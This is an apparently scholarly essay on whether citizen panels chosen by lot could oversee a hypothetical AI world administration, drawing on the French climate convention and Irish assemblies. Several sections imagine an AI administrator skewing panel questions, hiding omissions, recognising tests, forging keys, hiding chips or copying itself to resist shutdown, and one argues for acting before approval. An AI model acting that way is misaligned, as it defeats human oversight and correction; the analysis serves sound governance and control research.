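A beats B by 334 votes to 167, because groups 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Condorcet described cycles like this in the same work as his jury theorem.

If two-thirds of a panel prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, even when everybody votes honestly. When the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. A chair who wants C starts with A against B, and A wins but then loses to C. Starting with B against C produces A, and starting with A against C produces B.

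If the members of a large panel ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 9 per cent of the time. With ten options, no option would beat all the others in about half of cases. Real opinions are less random, so cycles are probably rarer. But an organiser who also drafts the options can look for an extra option that creates a cycle.

A yes-or-no verdict cannot produce a cycle, which is another reason to give panels narrow tasks, as Bagg recommends. An assembly with several options could settle the list first and then draw the order of votes by lot. In the example, each option would then have a one-in-three chance of winning, which is arbitrary but leaves the chair no influence.

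### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

France's climate convention, Vergne's main example, had a very open question to answer. The prime minister asked its 150 members for measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Emmanuel Macron had set up the convention in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018, partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what thirty social scientists saw at the meetings.

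The organisers started with 300,000 random phone numbers and set quotas for age, sex, education, region and type of job, but not for attitudes to climate change. The members were more worried about the environment than the public was. Including replacements, 159 people officially took part over the seven sessions. The whole exercise cost €6.7 million.

A governance committee set the agenda and the procedures. The prime minister named its two co-chairs, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, both from think tanks. They appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and two further seats rotated among the assembly's members. The committee also appointed 19 technical advisers and six legal experts, who turned the members' ideas into legal texts so that the government could use them directly. Giraudet and colleagues knew of no earlier citizens' assembly with a legal team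 like this. Professional facilitators led the discussions, and three guarantors monitored the fairness of the process.

| Power | How the organisers used it | How the members responded |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Divided the work into housing, work, transport, food and consumption, which left energy supply and nuclear power largely aside | Forced the carbon tax off the agenda and objected to a separate group on cross-cutting issues, which the committee then closed |
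| Wording | Had legal experts rewrite the proposals | Rejected 5 of 95 legal texts |
| Witnesses | Invited experts, often without explaining the choice | Asked for others and got some of them |
| Options | Grouped 150 measures into 44 blocks for the final vote | Complained, then voted on the blocks |

Each block contained between one and thirteen measures. The members learned the voting rules only a few hours before the vote. They approved 43 blocks containing 149 measures and rejected only a proposal to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. Lower speed limits on motorways passed with 60 per cent, and every other successful block got at least 85 per cent.

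Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block raised these figures. For example, if 60 per cent of members dislike one measure in a block of ten, but only a third of them dislike it enough to give up the other nine, the block passes with 80 per cent. Each member had also helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures, those from their own thematic group, and so took most of the rest on trust.

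On the carbon tax, the members resisted the organisers. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising it. During the second, a few members angrily interrupted a presentation on the subject, saying that they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the discussion never resumed. In the final session, 57 per cent of voters backed a five-year moratorium before anyone discussed an increase. Giraudet and colleagues treat the episode as evidence of independence, and a captured panel would probably not have behaved this way. But a few loud members had ended discussion of a topic on which a slim majority of those surveyed agreed with the experts. A faction can therefore take control of the agenda from the organisers without the panel as a whole ever gaining it.

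### What the observers could measure

There is little measured evidence of how much the organisers influenced the result. In the final session, 63 members answered questions about the people who had helped them.

| Number of members, out of 63, who said that these people... | Facilitators | Legal and technical advisers | Outside experts | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helped clarify the members' intentions | 52 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
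| took a direct part in forming intentions and objectives | 21 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| proposed measures the members had not thought of | 10 | 16 | 27 | 7 |

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the helpers refined proposals but played a limited role in suggesting new ones. The figures could also mean that the helpers' role was larger. A third of these members said that the facilitators, whose job was to manage the discussion, had helped to form the objectives, and more than two-fifths credited outside experts with measures the members had not thought of. The governance committee has the lowest number in each row, perhaps because it had little influence, or because members could not easily notice a decision made before they arrived to leave out nuclear power.

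A survey of impressions cannot separate these explanations. Organisers could do so by randomly assigning facilitators, or two versions of an agenda, to small groups and comparing the votes. The French researchers had no such comparison, and well under half of the participants answered the questions. The study was also not fully independent of the organisers, because co-author Jean-Michel Fourniau sat on the governance committee. In his own account, he asks who governs a citizens' assembly and argues that making assemblies permanent requires dealing with the power of the people who run them.

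The panel members' votes on whether to hold referendums are better evidence of their independence than the survey. Prominent committee members and guarantors encouraged the panel to put its proposals to a referendum. Between 60 and 80 per cent of panel members voted against doing so for the technical measures, partly because they doubted that the public would be as well informed as they were.

One recommendation looks more suspicious because it favoured the convention's host. The convention met at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly that Macron had considered replacing, and seven of the governance committee's members came from that council. The final report recommended giving the council a new role in public participation, which has no obvious connection with greenhouse gases. Nobody has shown that the council's representatives planted the idea, but an institution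 with a stake in the outcome should not help to set the agenda.

### How much France adopted

Macron rejected three proposals and promised to support the other 146, or 98 per cent. *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, a later review, reports that France carried out 20 per cent of the proposals, and another 51 per cent in modified form. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 ballots gave it zero, apparently in protest, and without those the average would have been about 4.2. The government estimated that its draft law would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and the High Council on Climate thought the true effect would be smaller.

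These figures differ mainly because they count different things, from a president's promises to tonnes of gas. "Modified" is also a very broad category. If a panel ordered the administration to send refrigerators within seven days and the administration changed this to "as soon as practicable", a reviewer could count the order as adopted in modified form. Verfassungsblog notes complaints that the climate law of July 2021 discarded or weakened many proposals. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale about a promise the state could not keep.

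The review also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed recommendations. This gives influence to the people who supply the detail. In France, they were largely the legal and technical advisers.

### Why the organisers of a powerful panel would become targets

Parliament could still change or ignore anything the French members proposed, so outsiders had limited reason to corrupt the process. In *Against Lottocracy*, Umbers (2018) doubts that panels would do as well with real power. According to *Umbers: Against Lottocracy* (2019), a summary on the blog Equality by Lot, he thinks evidence from citizens' juries does not carry over to legislatures, because legislatures attract outside pressure and self-interested bargaining. He also expects inexperienced members to be easy to lobby.

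Bagg also cites Umbers for the earlier point that powerful interests would try to capture a panel's staff. This can take far fewer bribes than capturing the panel itself. To be certain of a verdict from 500 jurors, a briber may need to bribe 251 of them, but to decide the assembly's vote on who gets vaccine first, he needs to bribe only the person who sets the order of the votes.

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, share Bagg's worry about both short and long terms of office, and add that permanent officials can delay any change they dislike until the next members arrive. They also see a dilemma in how much power to give a panel, since a strong one is worth capturing and a weak one is easy to bypass. One proposal they discuss would let a panel veto a single law each year, but they point out that a legislature could respond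 by splitting its programme into many small bills. An AI administration could similarly split one unpopular order into thousands.

A panel that can only accept or reject is also weak, because whoever writes the proposal need only make it slightly better, in the panel's view, than the existing arrangement. Suppose the administration keeps 10 per cent of the world's vaccine supply as a reserve under its own control. The typical panel member wants 30 per cent and prefers whichever option is closer to that. The administration wants 60 per cent. It can propose 49 per cent, which is 19 points from the member's ideal, while the existing 10 per cent is 20 points away. The panel accepts, although it would have chosen 30 per cent if it could amend the proposal. In general, if the existing level is *q* and the typical member's ideal is a higher level *m*, the panel will accept anything between *q* and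 2*m* − *q*.

Landa and Pevnick would keep elected governments and use panels mainly to inform voters. They argue that politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to use their power well, which people chosen by lot lack because they cannot stand again. This argument for elections is weaker when the executive is an AI that never faces a vote. The world authority could have an elected legislature to direct the AI, but without one, reducing the panels to an advisory role would remove the main check on the administration. The argument about capture still holds, though nobody has tested it on a panel with great power, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that there are no governments run by lottery to study.

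### When the organisers are AI systems

Capturing human organisers takes effort because they have their own opinions and careers, some will refuse a bribe, and one may talk to a journalist. If AI systems belonging to the administration choose the cases and draft the questions, nobody needs to capture them. The administration could also run every panel for as long as it lasted, whereas even permanent officials eventually retire.

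A single AI system organising thousands of panels a year could bias them all in the same direction. Human organisers would lean in different directions, so some of their biases would cancel out.

An AI could choose the wording of a question far more carefully than a clerk could. Suppose that fair-sounding versions of a question shift the vote by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A clerk who drafts three versions and uses the one most favourable to the administration gains about 2.5 points on average. An AI that drafts a thousand gains nearly 10, enough to turn a 55 per cent majority against the administration into a 55 per cent majority for it. Both figures assume that the drafter can perfectly predict how people will react, so the real gains would be smaller, though the AI would have records of every previous panel to learn from.

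Members of the French panel could often see when somebody overstepped, as when a co-chair of the governance committee spoke as an expert. Members working on housing found that a draft included fines and penalties they had not agreed to, and got the advisers to correct it. Omissions by an AI that assisted twenty small groups at once could be harder to notice, because it could leave out something different in each group and no member would hear all twenty conversations.

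Panels will still have good reasons to want AI staff. France's technical advisers gave the members only rough estimates of each measure's effect, days before the final vote, and never worked out the combined effect. An AI might do that work overnight. Engineers could also repeat an AI's work under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human facilitator. They could give the system the same facts with the parties' roles reversed and see whether its draft question still favoured the administration. The test would fail if the system recognised that it was being tested, so it would be safer to limit what the system does. It could calculate the effects of the options without drafting them, and a different developer's system could help word the question.

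### Taking the agenda away from the organisers

East Belgium, Belgium's German-speaking community, has a permanent Citizens' Council that chooses topics. Kalaycı and Micha mention that it has existed since 2019 alongside Citizens' Panels with rotating members. This separates the people who set a question from those who answer it, much as the 2014 design for an executive separates accusers from judges. Bouricius's legislature would have a larger panel to choose the issues, which *Democracy* describes as an agenda council of up to 400 people who would serve three years and investigate social problems with the help of professional staff.

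Such a council could easily have too much to read. If one person in 10,000 complained each year, there would be 820,000 complaints. Even if only one member read each complaint, each member of a 400-person council would have about eight to read every working day. The council would soon ask its staff or an AI to sort them, and the sorter would control much of the agenda. A council also adds a stage before any hearing can begin. Its three-year terms give organised interests time to cultivate its members.

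Petitions would let the public set topics directly if the panel had to hear them. The French convention's website received about 3,400 public suggestions, but the members hardly used them. Requiring the panel to hear any petition with enough signatures would prevent this, but a fixed number would favour large organisations. If the threshold were a million, one in six people in the region that waited for vaccine, including children, would have to sign, while a company with 200 million customers would need only one in 200 of them. It would be fairer to require signatures from 1 per cent of the people affected, or 60,000 in that region, though somebody would have to decide who was affected.

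Under a right of accusation, any citizen could bring a complaint without collecting signatures. This would attract frivolous complaints and professional accusers, as it did in Athens, but jurors could manage the screening. If twelve jurors spent an hour on each of the 820,000 complaints, the work would take 9.8 million hours, or about two and a half hours for each of the 4.1 million panel members in the earlier estimate for a worldwide system. The greater problem is a lack of coherence, because cases would arrive in whatever order people complained, and a jury that upheld one region's complaint might never learn that a bad rule was causing the same delay in fifty others.

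Random audits would prevent both the administration and outside groups from choosing the cases. But if the administration never considered sending refrigerators to a region, there would be no decision to select for an audit. Random audits would therefore work best alongside accusations, since residents can complain about something the administration failed to do.

None of these methods supplies good options for an open question, such as who should get vaccine first. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper presented on Equality by Lot, would have elected legislators submit rival proposals and a jury of about 500 to 1,000 people choose among them. Any single legislator could propose a bill or a topic, so no party could keep a popular idea off the ballot. One critic on the blog preferred to require support from a larger group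 of legislators, which would give organised parties more control over the list but make it shorter and easier to judge. With ten proposals, a jury that compared every pair would have to make 45 comparisons. The paper also describes juries as too slow for emergencies and would leave most emergency powers with the legislature.

Competition between proposals would stop the administration from getting its 49 per cent reserve. A rival could propose 48, which the typical member would prefer, then another could propose 47, and so on until somebody proposed 30. On questions with more than one dimension, the voting cycle could return, so the jury would still need to draw the order of votes by lot. Organised interests would probably write many of the proposals, but they would have a reason to expose faults in each other's proposals.

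An alternative to the 49 per cent reserve is easy to propose because the reserve is only a number. Writing an alternative vaccine schedule for eight billion people would require the administration's data and enough computing power to use it. Unless the law gave outside groups both, the administration's schedule would often be the only workable one the jury could choose.

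## What makes a panel's decision binding, and by what right it decides

Suppose the five hundred citizens find, by 340 votes to 160, that the administration broke its vaccine rule, and order it to send portable refrigerators to the region within thirty days. The refrigerators are in the administration's warehouses, and only its ships can carry them. If it sends nothing, the panel cannot carry out the order itself.

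Like a citizen panel, a national jury cannot enforce its own decisions. It depends on police, bailiffs and prison staff, and on officials who will obey a court even against their own minister. This usually works because the people who enforce the verdict are not the people on trial, and many of them would refuse an order to defy a judge. Under a world authority, the same AI systems might run the police, the payments and the ships, and would then control every means of enforcing a verdict against them.

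### Four ways to make a verdict bind

A panel would need leverage over the administration before any dispute began. At least four sources of leverage might work, but each depends on assumptions that could fail.

| Method | How it would work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Powers that lapse | A mandate expires unless a panel renews it | Ships, banks and police systems reject expired orders, and the administration cannot renew its own mandate |
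| Resources on approval | A custodian releases money or computing time only when a panel agrees | The administration has no hidden reserves and no other supplier |
| Separate shutdown authority | Human bodies outside the administration can switch it off | The switches work, no copies are running elsewhere, and people can manage without the system |
| AI built to accept correction | The administrator obeys a valid order to stop or change, even if it disagrees | Engineers can build such a system and can tell whether they have succeeded |

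If powers lapse unless a panel renews them, a panel's refusal takes effect without anyone having to act. Independent registrars could issue a new digital key every fourteen days, and the ships' software would reject orders signed with an old one. But if all deliveries stopped when a key expired, refusing to renew it would kill people, and panels would soon renew out of habit. With 26 renewals a year, a power that is no longer justified has a 26 per cent chance of lasting the year if each new panel has a 95 per cent chance of renewing it, and a 77 per cent chance if each has a 99 per cent chance. Panels would find it easier to refuse if they could let one part of the mandate lapse, such as vaccine deliveries in one region, while a spare system took over.

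Parliaments have long used their control of taxes to make monarchs listen, and a panel could use control of an administration's money or computing time in the same way. An administration that saved 2 per cent of its budget every month could, after fifty months, run for a month without approval. It could not save computing time, because unused chip hours are lost, but if it ran the chip factories it could build extra chips without recording them, so the custodian would need its own inspectors in the factories. Cuts could also hurt the wrong people, since slowing the system that schedules vaccinations might delay doses in fifty other regions.

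A shutdown is the most drastic of these measures. Rost argues that the authority to order one must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. A switch that only the administration's engineers understood would not meet this requirement. Suppose five separate bodies hold the switch, and the administration has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each one, independently of the rest. If all five must agree, the administration has a 67 per cent chance of being able to block a shutdown. If any three are enough, that chance falls to about 6 per cent. The 6 per cent figure would be higher in practice, because an argument or bribe that worked on one body might work on the others. The bodies holding the switch could also abuse it. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand.

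The fourth method is the only one under which the administration would deliver the refrigerators itself. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to shut it down or change its goals, even though it has incentives to resist. Rost describes it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible if it is capable of resisting. Somebody would also have to decide whose corrections count. If the system obeys its engineers, they govern the world, and if it obeys any properly certified panel, whoever certifies panels has a great deal of power.

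The other three methods also depend partly on corrigibility. A very capable system determined to resist would try to forge keys, hide chips or copy itself before anyone reached the switch. Outside controls would still help against a less capable system, or against human officials who misused an obedient one.

If all these methods failed, the panel could appeal to the public. In a 2022 symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, the political theorist Daniela Cammack points out that the *kratos* in the Greek word for democracy meant the power to prevail, especially physically. Cammack would like mass meetings to remind leaders that a crowd can overpower them. But crowds have often defeated governments because soldiers would not shoot and workers stayed at home, and an automated administration might not need soldiers or workers. A world authority could preserve some of this power by requiring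 human crews to release every shipment, though this would make deliveries slower and more expensive.

### Weeks against seconds

At a million decisions a day, the administration would make 14 million during a two-week hearing. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may be an intentional way to slow things down enough to reach legitimate and safe decisions. This delay is reasonable when an assembly is choosing aims, but the response to an outbreak can't be put off that long.

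Suppose the administration proposes diverting vaccine to an outbreak, and a panel needs *t* days to judge the plan. The plan is right with probability *g*. If it is right, each day of earlier action saves *b* lives. If it is wrong, it causes *h* extra deaths a day until the panel stops it. Acting first and facing review afterwards saves *gbt* − (1 − *g*)*ht* more lives on average than waiting for approval, so it is better on this measure whenever *gb* is greater than (1 − *g*)*h*.

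A slower panel raises the stakes, but it does not change whether the administration should act before the panel decides. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a day, the administration should act first as long as the plan would cause fewer than 900 deaths a day if it is wrong. Limits set in advance should therefore depend mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and review afterwards is enough for decisions below the limit. This assumes that the harm stops when the panel steps in. If it continues or grows, the case for waiting is stronger.

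The administration would supply most of the estimates in this formula, so it could make its plans look safer than they are. Panels could instead set the limits by type of action, so that, for example, any order closing a region's borders needs approval however safe the administration considers it. The on-call panel suggested earlier for emergencies could handle urgent requests. Thirty-six people in three daily shifts of twelve would cover all hours, although the twelve on the night shift would depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

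### What happened to the Irish recommendations

Ireland's panels could not enforce their recommendations, but they helped to change the constitution. Only a referendum can amend the Irish constitution, so the changes got their legal force from the voters. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and a later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended more liberal abortion law. Voters approved both changes but rejected others that began in a convention or assembly.

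| Subject of the referendum | Date | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | May 2015 | 62% |
| Letting people run for president at 21 instead of 35 | May 2015 | 27% |
| Allowing parliament to legislate for abortion | May 2018 | 66% |
| Removing the offence of blasphemy | October 2018 | 65% |
| Recognising families not based on marriage | March 2024 | 32% |
| Replacing a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care | March 2024 | 26% |

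The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the two defeats in 2024 were not simply verdicts on the assembly's work. Other recommendations never reached the voters. For example, the government agreed to hold a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 and then dropped the plan.

In the symposium that Mansbridge introduced, Christopher Achen and Landemore disagree about how much credit the panels deserve. Achen, a political scientist, notes that polls already showed majorities for change on marriage and abortion. He thinks politicians used the panels to avoid blame for opposing the Catholic Church. Apart from the successes on marriage, abortion and blasphemy, he found that none of the Irish panels' 50 proposals had become law, and neither had any from assemblies in Canada and Iceland. He says politicians dropped the assembly's detailed recommendations on abortion because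 those were unlikely to pass.

Landemore replies that without the panels the politicians could not have acted and might have been stuck for decades. She thinks a panel's job is to represent the public, so it succeeds when it agrees with a majority that politicians had ignored. She also cites OECD figures from outside Ireland, where authorities accepted at least half of a panel's recommendations in 81 per cent of the 55 cases with data, though accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out.

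Both accounts could be true. The Irish panels were useful to politicians who wanted a change but feared losing votes over it. An AI administration that never faced an election would have no such fear, and no reason to refer an awkward question to a panel. A worldwide referendum could give a panel's decision legal force only if someone other than the administration could call it and count the votes.

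### Whether the public must authorise decisions

Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, thinks votes like Ireland's provide something a lottery cannot. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) starts from Guerrero's claim that legislatures chosen by lot would follow public opinion more closely and govern better. Slater accepts both points for the sake of argument, then imagines an AI system called Landru, named after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*.

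Landru learns what people want from surveys and social media, and everyone agrees that its policies are better than the politicians'. Politicians start copying its policies and in time come to seem like expensive intermediaries, so a referendum hands all policy to Landru. On Guerrero's two criteria, Landru would do better than 300 people drawn by lot. It could take account of every resident's views, adjust policy as soon as opinion changed, and would not need the months that new panel members spend learning the subject. Anyone who cares only about those two criteria should therefore prefer the AI to the lottery. Slater acknowledges that Guerrero never claims they are all that matters.

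Slater thinks both systems lack authorisation. If an assistant orders new furniture without being asked, his employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. If she had told him to decide such things, he has not wronged her, but she still has not made the decision. Slater argues that a society, like a person, is autonomous only if it is the author of its important decisions. It cannot be the author of decisions made entirely by a few hundred strangers or a machine, however good those decisions are.

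As a remedy, Slater suggests that panel members explain their proposals to the public, which then votes on them. An AI could submit proposals in the same way if it gave reasons that at least some people could understand and explain to others. Slater sets no timetable, but he thinks the public needs more than an occasional say. He mentions a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, which would give someone who could vote from 18 and lived to 75 one or two votes.

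This standard would be unworkable if applied to every verdict, because the worldwide system of 8,200 juries estimated earlier would need more than twenty referendums a day. Just as the public isn't asked to ratify murder verdicts, the world's voters could instead approve the vaccine rule and the law that sets up the juries, and leave the juries to apply them.

### Why people outside the panel should accept its decision

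In *Should a Citizens' Assembly Complement the European Parliament?*, a collection edited by Bauböck and Nicolaidis (2025), the philosopher Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati object to giving panels the final say. They argue that when a panel and an elected parliament disagree, either parliament prevails and the panel is merely advisory, or the panel prevails and a few hundred people overrule representatives whom millions elected.

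Politicians who ignore voters can lose the next election, but panel members do not run for office. They are supposed to decide as they see fit after hearing evidence the rest of the public has not heard, so Lafont and Urbinati expect their views to diverge from the public's, and everyone else then has to defer to them blindly.

One defence of a panel's authority is that everybody had an equal chance of a seat. Lafont and Urbinati do not see why an equal chance of ruling should make anyone accept being ruled. On a world scale, the chance is also very small. Over fifty years, a person would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of serving if there were 4.1 million seats a year, and about a one in 330,000 chance if there were a single panel of 500 each year.

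Their objection is more convincing against an assembly than against an oversight jury. In the vaccine case, the jury decides whether the administration broke an existing rule. If it publishes its evidence and reasons, people outside the jury can check them, and those who have not read the storage records have good grounds to trust people who have. But when an assembly decides whether the old or the young get vaccine first, a resident who disagrees may have made no mistake that evidence could correct.

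For questions of that kind, Lafont and Urbinati would have many assemblies review proposals from civil society groups that had gathered a modest number of signatures. The assemblies would improve and rank the proposals, then send them to an authority that had to consider them or, where appropriate, to a referendum. This would work well for choosing a vaccine rule, but it would not help a region whose administration had broken the rule.

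Landemore argues that people drawn by lot can represent the public without being elected. Elected chambers worldwide heavily overrepresent the wealthy, the educated and men, and an assembly drawn by lot resembles the population much more closely. Cammack adds, in Mansbridge's symposium, that Athenian writers described judges and councillors chosen by lot as acting *hyper*, or "on behalf of", the city, the same word they used for elected ambassadors.

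Another contributor, Peter Stone, objects that giving each person an equal chance of power is not the same as letting the people act together. He accuses Landemore of leaving even less room for collective action than James Madison, who wanted to keep the people as a body out of American government. Landemore calls this a distortion. She wants citizens to be able to start referendums by collecting signatures, and considers mass votes necessary for the whole system's legitimacy. Landemore, Slater and Lafont all give the wider public a vote, though Landemore would let panels make far more of the law between votes.

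### Who holds the panel to account

Athenian jurors answered to nobody for their verdicts, and it would be frightening to give the same freedom to a world panel that could dismiss the administrator. Modern juries, by contrast, are held accountable partly by the institutions around them, including the judge who supervises the case, as the law professor Ethan Leib argues.

Leib would also make members' duties explicit, perhaps with an oath. At the French climate convention, 35 per cent of members said they spoke only for themselves, and just 22 of the 150 claimed to speak for the public. This may be acceptable in an advisory assembly, but a juror who said he was voting for his own interests, or those of his race, would have misunderstood the job.

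A world authority could punish panel members for taking bribes but not for their verdicts, because members would soon obey an administration that could get them punished for a decision. It could also require written reasons and allow one appeal to a fresh panel. That second panel would be just as hard to hold to account as the first, and a third would have the same problem. The public could have the final say by voting to change the rules for all future panels, without changing individual verdicts.

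The administration should not convene the panels that oversee it. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* raises the question of whether an organisation that commissions a process meant to govern it is submitting to real oversight or only seeking legitimacy. A long run of favourable verdicts from panels the administration had convened would be weak evidence that it deserved to rule.

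### Freedom from domination

Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state's power is justified only if it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. He rejects two other possible justifications, that the state benefits its citizens and that the people who run it are expert and virtuous. An excellent AI administrator could do very well on both, but Pettit's objection is that a benevolent despot could provide every benefit and still be a despot. He quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".

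Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them say what they like at election time, because they speak by his permission. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it. An administration that controlled the storage records could therefore interfere with the region's residents by misrepresenting what the records show, even if it withheld no doses.

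Pettit's practical standard is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason for fear or deference. If a clinic director in the region has reason to soften her complaint about the delay because the same administration will decide her next shipment, she is dominated, even if the administration would never punish her. Pettit allows that social norms and the threat of ostracism can sometimes restrain powerful people without law. An AI may not care what anyone thinks of it, so the clinic director would need more formal protection.

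Pettit requires citizens to share equally in controlling what the state does, but he does not require each of them to consent to it. By this standard, even a perfectly representative panel gives the region's residents no control if the administration can ignore it, so the panel's right to decide depends on its means of enforcement. But a panel that could do whatever it liked would itself dominate the residents. Restricting it to narrow questions, requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing appeals would limit that danger, though Rost doubts that any arrangement can satisfy Pettit's standard if the capability gap is wide enough.

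Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious wrong is to stand below another person in a hierarchy. On his view, both parties to such a hierarchy must be natural persons, so an AI could not be anyone's superior. A world in which a few officials direct the AI might then be worse than one in which the AI answers to no particular human. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, and the region's residents would probably care less than he does whether a person or an AI had kept them waiting.

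### Peoples who disagree about government itself

Pettit thinks that people who object to a legitimate state's laws should contest them within the system, through courts, elections, protest or civil disobedience. But many of the world's people would object to the system itself. Some of the five hundred panel members may think that religious scholars, a king or a single party should make such decisions, and others may want no world government at all. A majority vote cannot settle this disagreement, because the losers never accepted that the panel had the right to hold the vote. Pettit observes that foreign residents who dislike a state's rule are formally free to go home, but people who dislike a world authority's rule would have no other state to go to.

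Landemore calls the question of whether panels need a homogeneous population "the real crux of the matter". She offers the example of Iceland in 999, when the island's assembly switched from paganism to Christianity after hearing some impressive speeches. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in the same symposium, is reluctant to generalise from such an astonishing case. He also questions her use of a theorem that diverse groups can solve problems better than able ones, because the theorem assumes that everyone has the same objective. He finds her comparison of Switzerland and Belgium more promising. It suggests that democratic conditions make disagreement easier to manage.

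The European Union has a milder version of the problem. In GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, the political theorist Richard Bellamy asks how far a European citizens' assembly could repair what he calls the "demoi-cratic disconnect". The term refers to the union as several peoples (*demoi* in Greek) instead of one. Slater's demand for authorisation is harder to meet here too, because someone has to decide which group does the authorising.

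Under a simple world majority, the ten most populous countries, which have more than half of humanity, could approve a world authority over the objections of all the others. Requiring a majority in each of the United Nations' 193 member states would make approval very unlikely. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of approving, all of them would approve only about one time in 20,000. A reasonable compromise would be to require a majority of voters worldwide and a majority of countries, much as Switzerland requires majorities of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. This would still bind people who had voted no, so there is good reason to let each people decide matters that hardly affect anyone else.

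### The case for local bodies

Stefaan Verhulst of The GovLab, a governance research group, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, would begin with those local matters. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they criticize global consultations for producing statements too broad to act on. The 2021 Global Assembly's declaration included seven single-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement humanity's best chance, and Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete effect.

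Local bodies are said to have four advantages. Local people know how an AI system affects their own hospitals and schools. They trust decisions more when they can watch and influence them. A community can give or withhold a "social licence", meaning informal consent that goes beyond compliance with the law. And local assemblies have time to weigh the trade-offs and are close to officials who can act on the result. A GovLab database lists 153 examples of local AI governance, but that number does not show how many of them worked. DemocracyNext has advised two cities and two regions, including Vilnius and Central Oregon, and its *New Paper* draws lessons from this work for making assemblies permanent.

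Verhulst and Chwalisz want AI to be governed in several layers, with local assemblies informing the global one. Most of their arguments for local bodies would still apply under a world authority. In the vaccine case, a local assembly could find out in a day which cold stores worked, and its members would know the nurses who run them.

An automated administration would put local assemblies under constant pressure to give up their tasks. Rost distinguishes two reasons for local government. The first is efficiency, which favours giving each task to the lowest level that can do it effectively. If an AI does everything better, efficiency favours moving every task to the top. The second is that communities value governing themselves, even when somebody else could do it more efficiently, and only this reason would protect a local assembly from a more capable administration.

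Local bodies could also help to enforce panels' verdicts. If regions owned their cold stores, kept their own records and employed their own clinic staff and police, enforcing a verdict would not depend entirely on the administration the panel had condemned. A region could buy refrigerators itself and charge the administration for them. But regional police might protect a corrupt governor from a panel, so they would need to answer to the panels too.

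A region can repair its own vaccine refrigerators, but it cannot decide alone how much of the world's vaccine it receives, because every extra dose comes from another region's supply. That decision needs a body that the other regions also accept and that can make the administration ship the doses.
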